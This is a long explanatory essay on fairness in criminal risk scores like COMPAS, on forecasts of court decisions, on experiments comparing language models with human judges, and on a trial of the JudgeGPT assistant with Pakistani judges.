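The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing within limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias. The warning must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's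 population and that it was not developed for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. If a judge rejects probation partly because a score suggests that the offender would be dangerous in the community, the score is part of the reason the offender goes to prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court avoided this problem by finding that the sentencing judge, who had said the sentence would have been the same without the score, had given it "little or no weight". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

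### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica started from people who did not reoffend and asked how many had been flagged. Northpointe started from people with high scores and asked how many reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two answers depend on each other through one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
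- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as high risk.

The equation follows from counting people. Multiplying p by (1 − FNR) gives the reoffenders whom the tool flags, as a share of the group. Of all the people flagged, a share PPV reoffend and a share (1 − PPV) do not, so multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the people flagged wrongly, also as a share of the group. Dividing by (1 − p), the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

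Suppose that a risk score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups, but 50 per cent of the first group reoffends and 30 per cent of the second. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 per cent, in the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17 per cent, in the second.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 180 |
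| Reoffend, rated low risk | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend, rated low risk | 300 | 580 |
| Flagged people who reoffend (PPV) | 300 of 500 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

A person labelled high-risk is equally likely to reoffend in either group, as Northpointe would want. But someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second, which was ProPublica's complaint. No adjustment can remove this conflict while the base rates differ, unless the tool produces no false positives.

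In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. This difference explains much, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica found. With the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate of about 38 per cent instead of 45. Chouldechova also compared non-reoffenders, adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, and found that the odds of a high-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Her adjustment assumed that each extra year of age has the same effect, so some of this difference may be due to age.

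A court can choose which measure to satisfy, but each choice has a drawback. If the tool in the example had error rates of 40 per cent in both groups, a high-risk label would mean a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and only 39 per cent in the second. In the Broward data, keeping the label's meaning equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate would mean missing around 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to let the label's meaning differ, which a court could do by setting a different cut-off for each group. Two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which would be hard to defend in court.

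The harm from these errors also depends on how courts use the label. If a high-risk label added ten months to a sentence, Broward's error rates would give Black defendants who were not going to reoffend about two months more, on average, than white defendants who were not going to reoffend. ProPublica's measure captures this harm directly. If the label instead gave people a place on a treatment programme, reoffenders wrongly labelled low-risk would miss out, and in Broward that would affect a larger share of white reoffenders than Black reoffenders.

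All of these figures depend on arrests and charges, which are an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders who do the same things, the true base rates are closer together than 51 and 39 per cent. Some of the white defendants whom both sides counted as non-reoffenders would then have reoffended without being caught.

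### An algorithm against New York's bail judges

The COMPAS figures do not show whether judges would predict any better without a score. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested this on bail decisions in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. From the records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, they set aside about 203,000 for a final check, trained an algorithm on 80 per cent of the rest and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. The algorithm used the charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. The main results are about missed court dates, which the researchers call "crime".

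Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and 56.3 per cent of those released from that group failed to appear. In a simulation, releasing people in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent without jailing any more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 41.8 per cent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. A suitably designed rule could achieve gains and also reduce racial disparities in jail. In a national dataset of felony defendants, which also counted rearrests, the two reductions were smaller, at 18.8 and 24.5 per cent.

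Some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges. When judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of their mood or a defendant's appearance, their decisions tended to get worse, which fits Sunstein's argument about noise.

### Defendants whose outcomes are unknown

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and record. A judge releases 70, and 14 of those, or 20 per cent, miss court. A simulation of an algorithm that would also release the other 30 might assume the same rate and add six missed dates. But the judge may have jailed those 30 because of something missing from the data, such as a remark about leaving the state. If half of them would have missed court, releasing them would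 add 15 missed dates, and the simulation would make the algorithm look better than it is.

To reduce this problem, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the largely random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, so the behaviour of people released by lenient judges showed what many of those jailed by strict judges would have done. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter ones jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher and had 18.7 per cent fewer failures to appear. If they had jailed the riskiest people first, they would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points. This comparison only involves jailing people whom lenient judges had released, so the researchers did not have to guess how anyone already in jail would have behaved. The larger headline gains do depend on such guesses, although the results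 were broadly similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that missing outcomes also make it harder to measure discrimination by bail algorithms. A false positive rate should include everyone who would not have reoffended if released, but nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done. If judges more often jail people of one race who would not have reoffended, a rate calculated only from released defendants may be misleading for that group.

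### Evidence since the bail study

Later research gives less reason to expect such large gains from the tools that courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the comparisons between judges and algorithms as mixed. In one 2025 study they review, the PSA's recommendations had a higher false positive rate than judges deciding alone, and following them would have led to harsher use of cash bail than necessary. They also report a 2024 reanalysis of the New York data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who made fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. An algorithm did better than the judges where they made such mistakes, but the result of replacing every decision depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

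The New York algorithm may have done better than the PSA partly because it learned complex patterns from hundreds of thousands of local cases. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an ordinary logistic regression also beat the New York judges, though the machine learning model's gains were 25 per cent larger than the regression's.

Algorithms have a clearer advantage over members of the public. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm, and got nearly the same result. On three other datasets, however, the algorithms were more accurate than people. Their advantage was especially large when participants did not immediately learn whether each prediction was right, as is usually the case for judges.

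*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to test whether decision-makers treat people with the same risk alike, without comparing error rates. The researchers applied it to 2.2 million police stops in New York. They used the recorded details of each stop to estimate the chance that the person had a weapon, then compared how often officers frisked people with similar chances. At the same estimated risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, by about 15 percentage points. A standard analysis that adjusted for every recorded detail showed a gap of only 3 to 4 points, because some of those details, such as "furtive movements", were related to race but did little to predict weapons.

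Applied to bail, this method would be closer to Northpointe's side of the dispute. If a court estimated risk accurately and used one cut-off for everyone, the method would show no disparity, even if false positive rates differed widely between groups. Some outcomes are also missing from the data, because police know whether someone had a weapon only if they search. The large gaps in the New York data remained when the researchers allowed for substantial errors in the risk estimates.

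None of these comparisons shows how judges respond to a score, which takes field trials to find out.

### Fairness to one defendant

ProPublica illustrated its original article with two people from Florida. Borden, who is Black, had a high-risk score but faced no new charges in the next two years. Prater, who is white, had a low-risk score and later went to prison for eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. The contrast is weak evidence of bias, because even a perfectly calibrated score would produce many such pairs. Among Broward County defendants with a medium or high score, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend.

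Loomis similarly objected that the judge had sentenced him on group data. The developer writes in its own guide that risk assessment "is about predicting group behavior". Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not take into account.

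Judges also rely on information about groups. A judge who refuses bail to a man because he missed three court dates is drawing on what she knows about other people with similar records, so using group data can't be enough to make a score unfair. But the man can tell the judge he was in hospital on all three dates, and she can change her estimate of the risk. A fixed formula will still count three missed dates unless someone has written in an exception. If the formula is secret, he may not know that the dates mattered.

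Even an accurate risk score is also a weaker justification for a sentence than for a bail decision. Bail decisions depend mainly on prediction, whereas a sentence should also reflect what the offender deserves. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit a burglary together. The 19-year-old may well get a higher risk score because of his age, but his age does not make him more blameworthy. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly for this reason, and they warn that better predictions of reoffending would not show that anyone could improve on judges' sentences.

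Unequal false positive rates can show that a tool wrongly labels people who would not reoffend as high risk more often in one group than in another. Unequal predictive values can show that the same label corresponds to different rates of reoffending in different groups. Either finding may be a good reason to change the tool or stop using it, but neither shows whether a particular defendant's sentence was right. Even if the base rates were equal and COMPAS satisfied both measures, Loomis could still ask why his record justified six years of confinement. The judge would have to answer that in the reasons for the sentence, and the answer would be incomplete if it relied on a score the judge could not explain.

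## Tests in which machines predict or decide cases

Risk scores estimate what a defendant will do, while other software predicts what a court will decide. In some recent experiments, researchers have given a language model the case file and asked it for a ruling. A prediction is correct if it matches the court's decision, even if that decision was bad. A ruling has to follow from the law and the facts, so anyone who tests a machine as a judge must first establish the correct answer, which has proved difficult.

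### Predictions from finished judgments

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained a program to predict from the wording of a case whether the court had found a violation. The program was right 79 per cent of the time, and many similar studies followed.

The program worked from published judgments, however, and a court writes its judgment after it has decided. Knowing the result can affect which facts the court mentions and how it words them. If a prisoner complains about a small cell, for example, a court that has ruled against him may stress that he spent six hours a day outdoors, while a court that has ruled for him may mention this only briefly. A program can learn to recognise such signs, but they cannot help a prisoner who wants to know his chances before he files, because the court has not yet written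 a judgment.

Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues point out that almost all systems built to predict court decisions rely on material available only after the outcome is known. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) distinguishes forecasting from the easier tasks of finding an outcome stated in the text and sorting finished judgments by outcome. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found that only about 7 per cent did so.

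Language models have brought the problem back in another form, because their training text may cover events after the date of the supposed forecast. *TEMPO* (2026) gives an example from a disability benefits case, *Luther v. Berryhill*, with a cut-off date of 4 June 2018. Despite a hint about the date, a model offered six pieces of evidence, three of them dated after the cut-off: a court ruling that June, an appeal decision in August and a petition to the Supreme Court in October. In the model's account both rulings went against the claimant, who in fact won, so it apparently got the later events wrong too.

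### Forecasts of undecided cases

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by using only what was on the court record at the time of each forecast. The researchers collected 102,721 American civil cases, trained a model on the earliest 80 per cent and tested it on the rest. At each new filing, the model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Its forecasts were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a simpler model given only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of party, and 45 per cent for always guessing settlement.

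The full model was much more accurate when it gave a win or a loss a chance of more than 90 per cent. Those forecasts were right 95 to 97 per cent of the time, but only about one filing in twenty produced one.

Some cases may have clear outcomes for reasons that have little to do with the law, which would weaken the argument for automating them. Many claims in state courts come from companies that sue large numbers of people who have no lawyer, and a defendant who expects to lose may never reply. A forecast that the company will win is then accurate whether or not the defendant owed the money.

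In the hardest cases, additional information about the facts, similar disputes, the judge and the lawyers did not make the forecasts more accurate, and neither did more filings. Among cases of similar length, late forecasts were no more certain than early ones. The law may leave these cases open, or the result may depend on things that only the parties know. Lera and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

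Forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions have higher accuracy figures, but a simple guess is often right there too. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on the court's cases from 2010 onwards and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 82 per cent of outcomes correctly, against 76 per cent for a crowd of human forecasters and 73 per cent for always guessing that the court would reverse the lower court's decision. The court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the model's lead over the crowd was three or four cases. The crowd was better at predicting the votes of individual justices, by about 80 per cent to the model's 74.

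Stiglitz's model also used the justices' questions at oral argument, and a version without them did notably worse. The forecasts therefore depended partly on the justices' reactions to the case, information that would not exist if a machine replaced the judges.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four language models forecast every argued case of the following term and concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the court's ordinary ideological alignment, and little from the details of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the court then decided on narrow technical grounds. A forecast that a conservative justice will side with the other conservatives may well be correct, but no judge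 could give it as a reason in a ruling. Accurate forecasts can help a client decide whether to settle, but they are weak evidence that a machine could do a judge's job.

### A war crimes appeal

Better evidence comes from giving a machine the same case as human judges. Posner and Saran did this in *Judge AI* (2026) with GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model when they began. They reused an experiment published by Spamann and Klöhn in 2016, in which 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal closely modelled on a real one at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding crimes by forces he had supported with supplies and personnel. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

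The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that required no such proof, which supported the conviction. The others received one that required it, which supported overturning the conviction. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The trial judgment against the two men was otherwise almost identical, so a judge who followed only the law should have treated them alike.

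Legal scholars call this formalism, which means deciding by the legal rule and disregarding legally irrelevant matters such as sympathy. Realists hold that judges in practice also respond to policy, morality and their feelings about the parties, and some realists think judges should respond to at least some of these.

Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgments came to about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could take in at once, so they first had it summarise the judgment and the precedent. They gave it the agreed facts and both sides' arguments in full. Spamann and Klöhn had also repeated their experiment with 91 students, so we can compare how often judges, students and GPT-4o upheld the conviction.

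| Precedent and defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction, sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Supports conviction, unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Against conviction, sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Against conviction, unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Posner and Saran report most of these results as differences between groups, from which the percentages follow to within a point or so.

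The largest gap between GPT-4o and the judges is in the first row, where the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but most of the judges overturned it. Across all four versions, the precedent made a statistically significant difference to GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not. The reverse was true of the judges. They upheld the sympathetic man's conviction about twice as often when the precedent was against it as when the precedent supported it, which no theory of judging explains. With 31 judges divided among four versions, a few unusual decisions could produce this result.

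GPT-4o was not a very strict formalist, though. When the precedent supported overturning a conviction, it still upheld about three-quarters of the time, a higher share than the students did. The precedents were only persuasive, so departing from them broke no rule. But Posner and Saran suspect a general bias towards upholding, perhaps because appeal courts uphold most decisions and the model's training text reflects that. A defendant with a strong appeal should probably worry more about this bias than about the model's lack of sympathy.

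A language model's decisions can also vary by chance. When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 decisions changed, although the overall pattern did not. They also cite a 2025 study in which some language models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of cases, even with the randomness setting at zero. These results weaken the argument that algorithms treat like cases alike, at least for models of that generation.

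Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result to the one they chose, which GPT-4o never did. But the judges had only an hour for a file that included a judgment as long as two novels.

### Attempts to make the machine judge like a human

Posner and Saran tried several ways of steering GPT-4o towards the judges' results. They told it to take sympathy into account because real judges often do. It mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work in its reasons but still upheld the conviction. They also asked it to predict how judges with five different legal philosophies would decide, and it predicted that they would disagree. But when they told it to decide the case under each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When applying legal realism, it argued that the existing law was good policy.

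GPT-4o showed a measurable sympathy effect under only one instruction. When told to play a legal scholar assessing the trial court's ruling, it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran say this brought it closer to the judges, but the effect they describe runs in the opposite direction, since the judges were more lenient towards him.

They also repeated the experiment with other models, and in most tests the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models they tried, was so far from the judges' results that it must have overturned nearly every conviction when the precedent was against conviction, while the students overturned only about 40 per cent. GPT-4.1 tended at one setting to decide against the precedent.

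Sympathy affected the decisions in four of eight tests with models that could read the full documents, and in one of those four the sympathetic defendant did worse. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries may have removed the subtle cues about the defendant's character. But by their account those cues were in the agreed facts and the parties' arguments, which GPT-4o read in full, so this explanation is unlikely.

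### A car accident and a cap on damages

In the second experiment in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more routine problem than a war crimes appeal, one that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car accident while her friend is driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Under Nebraska law she can recover all of it, but Kansas law, as it stood when the judges took part, capped such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

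Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a more open standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived at the time. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other, so the Wyoming and South Dakota courts should reach opposite results on the same facts. The experimenters also varied which person was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times, this time without needing summaries.

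GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases (52 per cent). Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on GPT-5's answers or the judges'.

However, the judges' errors mostly favored the injured woman. When Nebraska law was the expected answer, 23 of 33 judges chose it, but only 9 of 28 chose Kansas law when it was expected, which would have cost her $500,000. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought the cap unjust and looked for a way around it. Klerman and Spamann had also raised this possibility, though the numbers are too small to establish it.

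The 52 per cent figure also depends heavily on South Dakota, where 48 of the 61 judges had to imagine they were sitting. Only 22 of those 48 gave the expected answer, compared with 10 of the 13 in the Wyoming version. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law allows only one answer. The state's standard requires judges to consider where the injury and the careless driving took place, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge who chose Kansas pointed out that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been there. Choosing Kansas was not an error if that is a legitimate reading of the standard.

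Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 made a plain mistake. They relied on the fact that the two people lived in different states by the time of the lawsuit, although the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. Even if the other 12 were all using their discretion properly, the judges' overall score would rise only to 72 per cent. In Wyoming, where the rule is clear, two of the three judges who departed from it invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

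On this problem, GPT-5 was more reliable than the judges by any reasonable measure. But its 200 runs covered only eight versions of one dispute, and each judge had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. A test on 50 different disputes, with one run each, would better measure how well GPT-5 handles the law in general.

Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but the other models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 per cent, and two models in only 50 per cent. One of those two, GPT-4.1, always chose the state where the parties lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors. GPT-4o's mistakes looked more human. Of its 21 wrong answers, 12 contained the same confusion about where the parties lived, and seven mentioned that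 Nebraska had no cap.

Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5, so these weaker results are limited evidence of how current systems perform. The facts in both experiments were also already fixed, a limit that better models do not remove. The parties had agreed on them in the war crimes appeal, and an earlier judge had made findings in the car accident case. The tribunal in the disability appeal would have to decide whether to believe a claimant who says she can't stand for more than ten minutes. Nobody in either experiment had to make that kind of decision.

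### Whether stricter judges are better judges

Posner does not conclude from these results that machines should replace judges. In a lecture in April 2026, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Posner and Saran argue more formally in the war crimes study that if following the precedent made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it would make the students better judges too, which few people believe.

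The argument proves less than they think, because experienced judges may be better than students at the whole job, which includes running hearings, assessing witnesses and persuading parties to settle, but worse at keeping their feelings about a defendant out of a verdict. The comparison with students also fits the newest models poorly. Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent much more closely than the students did, so its results resemble those of neither group.

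Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, takes the opposite view from Posner. He argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written, should welcome machine judges, and that those who reject the idea are not really textualists. He imagines a new country in 2030 where elected humans write the laws and an official language model applies them. People could ask the model for an opinion before they act, and the same model would later decide the case, which would make decisions more predictable than in most human courts.

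A realist would reply that no legislature foresees every case, and that judges who bend a rule when it produces a bad result make the law more acceptable to the people who live under it. Posner and Saran are sympathetic to this view and suggest that this apparent weakness in human judges may be a strength.

The war crimes experiment supports that reply less well than the other experiment does. Two men had done the same things, and the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the one who showed no remorse. Remorse is normally a reason for a shorter sentence, not for an acquittal. Posner and Saran mention that a judge might conceivably take remorse as a sign that the man never had a guilty intention, but none of the judges gave that as a reason. It is hard to see what the legal system gains from this flexibility.

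Avoiding the damages cap is easier to defend, because a judge who objects to the cap would object to it for every badly injured person, likeable or not. Courts in 14 American states have struck down such caps, and the Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the experiment, so the judges who tried to avoid the cap may just have anticipated that change. But the Kansas court overturned the cap openly, in a ruling that lawyers could criticise and other courts could cite. A trial judge who avoids a cap by misstating where someone lived helps one claimant without changing the law for later ones.

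So a strict machine is a better judge where the law is clear and most people accept what it requires. Posner and Saran similarly propose at the end of the war crimes study that machines might decide low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically and there is a social consensus for applying them that way, with human judges able to review the results. Because a consensus can break down, they want humans to keep ultimate control. In 2018, for example, a machine would have applied the damages cap correctly. Every capped award would have added to the reasons for abolishing the cap, but only a court with the authority to strike it down could have acted on those reasons.

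Posner and Saran offer two explanations for the machines' formalism. Language models learn from judgments and textbooks, which present judges as merely applying the law, so the rarer realist account may have little effect on them. Developers may also have trained the models to respect the rule of law. Either way, a developer could change the behaviour with further training on different material, which neither experiment tried. To train a machine to depart from the law in the right cases, someone would have to decide which cases those are, and judges disagree about that. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner wants a person to decide close cases, so that other people can dispute the decision.

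### When another model gives another answer

Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study suggesting that the models differ in their values as well as their strictness. If so, a court can't choose among them by testing their accuracy alone. Rizner and a co-author, Matthew Krzus, collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract. In each case, the client had a better offer and could profit from it even after fully compensating the other party. Some legal thinkers regard a contract as a choice between performing and paying, so that breaking it in these circumstances is harmless or even desirable, while others regard it as a promise, which money alone can't excuse breaking.

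GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro did so 71.3 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. All five systems correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001, so the difference did not come from arithmetic.

Small changes in the request also affected the systems differently. When the researchers told the systems to act as the client's lawyer, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often, while GPT-5 still recommended it every time. When a clause fixed the damages for breach in advance, the systems recommended breach 8.9 points more often on average. Experiments with people have found the same tendency.

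Rizner works for Filevine, a company that sells legal technology. Advising a client also differs from judging, because a court would normally ask whether someone broke a contract and what they owe, not whether they ought to have broken it. The five systems might well agree on the court's questions, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed in every version of the car accident. Their disagreement should matter most where the law calls for a value judgment, such as whether a contract term is unfair or which parent a child should live with.

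In such cases, the choice of model partly determines the result. Human judges also differ in their values, but a court system that bought a single model would apply one outlook to everyone. Kieffaber's imaginary country would face the most extreme version of this problem, because whoever trained the official model would influence every open question of law.

Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which models and instructions they use and check important advice on more than one system. He also suggests that parties who expect to use AI in their dealings name a "model of record" in the contract. Two companies can negotiate such a clause, but a benefits claimant would have to accept whichever model the agency had bought.

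## Trials of AI assistance for judges and court staff

Most courts that use AI give it to a person who stays responsible for the decision, so tests of AI working alone don't show whether it improves that person's work. To find that out, researchers have to give the tool to some people and withhold it from others. Two studies from July 2026 did this, one with trial judges in Pakistan and the other with law students who reviewed debt cases from Los Angeles.

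### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with the judiciary and tested with 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total. It combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search picks the ten best-matching passages, and the model writes an answer that cites them in footnotes.

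The trial varied both the tool and the training. One course taught judges how to use JudgeGPT, which tasks suited it and how to check for invented citations. It consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments. The other course covered technology and law in general and gave no instruction on JudgeGPT.

| Recruited | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Training began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
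| First round | 487 | Yes | Targeted | March 2024 |
| First round | 492 | Yes | Targeted | September 2024 |
| Second round | 218 | Yes | Targeted | February 2025 |
| Second round | 180 | Yes | General | February 2025 |
| Second round | 182 | No | General | February 2025 |

Press accounts differ on the number of judges involved. An IEEE Spectrum article, *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), reports that the researchers began offering the tool to 1,559 judges in 2024, but 182 of them had no access during the trial. Those judges may have gained access later, since the number of accounts rose by 183 in June 2025. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* mentions chat logs from about 1,500 judges, but the researchers' summary of the logs covers 805.

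The researchers assigned the judges to groups in two random draws. According to *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), a design document from October 2024, the first draw split 979 judges into a group that trained at once and a group that waited until September. Another 580 judges then signed up, and a second draw in October divided them among the last three groups in the table. Everyone without access therefore came from the second round, while more than four-fifths of the judges with targeted training came from the first. Before any training, the second-round judges reported lighter workloads and less confidence in their legal research than the first-round judges did.

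The trial's registration entry, Ash and Mehmood's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), records another draw in April 2024, when the researchers added 205 newcomers to the 492 waiting judges and divided all 697 between courses in September and November. The October document doesn't mention this draw and puts the original 492 in the September course, so the April plan may not have gone ahead.

Targeted training with access raised the share of judges who said they used generative AI frequently by 13 percentage points overall. In the cleanest comparison, which limits the targeted group to the 218 second-round judges, the increase was about 8 points and not statistically significant. The platform's records show a larger gap. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had each logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, while those who took the general course had logged in about 20 times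 and sent fewer than 50. Targeted training probably increased use, but some of that gap may reflect keener judges signing up first.

About 55 per cent of the judges in the comparison group, who did not have JudgeGPT, said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week.

### A 6.3 per cent rise in resolved cases

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to the first group of 487. They compared how the number of resolved cases changed in 2024 in districts with higher and lower shares, across 118 districts. They estimate that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if every judge had the tool and the targeted training. In the median district, one judge in five belonged to the first group, which implies 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the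 average district's 29,200.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that he found the gain credible, but there are several reasons to doubt its size. A share of judges can't exceed 1, yet the researchers' summary statistics list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. If the analysis used those values, a few districts could have determined the result.

The year 2024 was also unusual because Pakistan's district courts closed about 5 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023. The method removes any increase that adds the same number of cases to every district, but a 50 per cent increase everywhere adds far more cases in Lahore than in a small rural district. If the big districts also had the highest recorded exposure, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include part of a national trend. A second version of the analysis, which adjusted for court size differently, also found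 an increase, but the increase was only marginally significant with all the controls included.

The implied effect on each judge is also very large. The researchers calculate that a trained judge resolves 38.5 more cases a month than the usual 115. From April to August 2024, when only the first group had accounts, users sent about 21 prompts per account each month. Each prompt would therefore have led to nearly two extra resolved cases. A judge might reuse one good template in dozens of similar cases, but it is hard to believe this happened on such a scale.

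The widely reported return of $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same estimate. The calculation is also based on the assumption that eight judges with JudgeGPT can replace ten without it, and it includes the cost of running the system but not of building it, maintaining it or supporting its users. Pakistan has not cut any posts as a result. The trial is reasonable evidence that JudgeGPT did not slow the courts down, but weaker evidence that it sped them up by 6 per cent.

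### Appeals and the quality of judgments

Faster courts might be more careless, so Mehmood and colleagues checked the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which averaged 19.4. This rate fell by less than 1 per cent in districts with more trained judges, and the fall was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

Even a clear fall in appeals would have been weak evidence of better justice, because someone who loses unfairly may be unable to afford an appeal or may not know that one is possible. The figures also cover only appeals within the district courts. Appeals to the High Courts, and the rulings that would show whether the trial judge was wrong, may take years.

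Timing can also lower the appeal rate without any change in the quality of rulings. An average district has about 565 appeals for 29,200 resolved cases, or 19.4 per 1,000. If it resolved 1,848 more cases near the end of the year and nobody had appealed them yet, the rate would drop to 18.2 per 1,000, even if every extra ruling was wrong.

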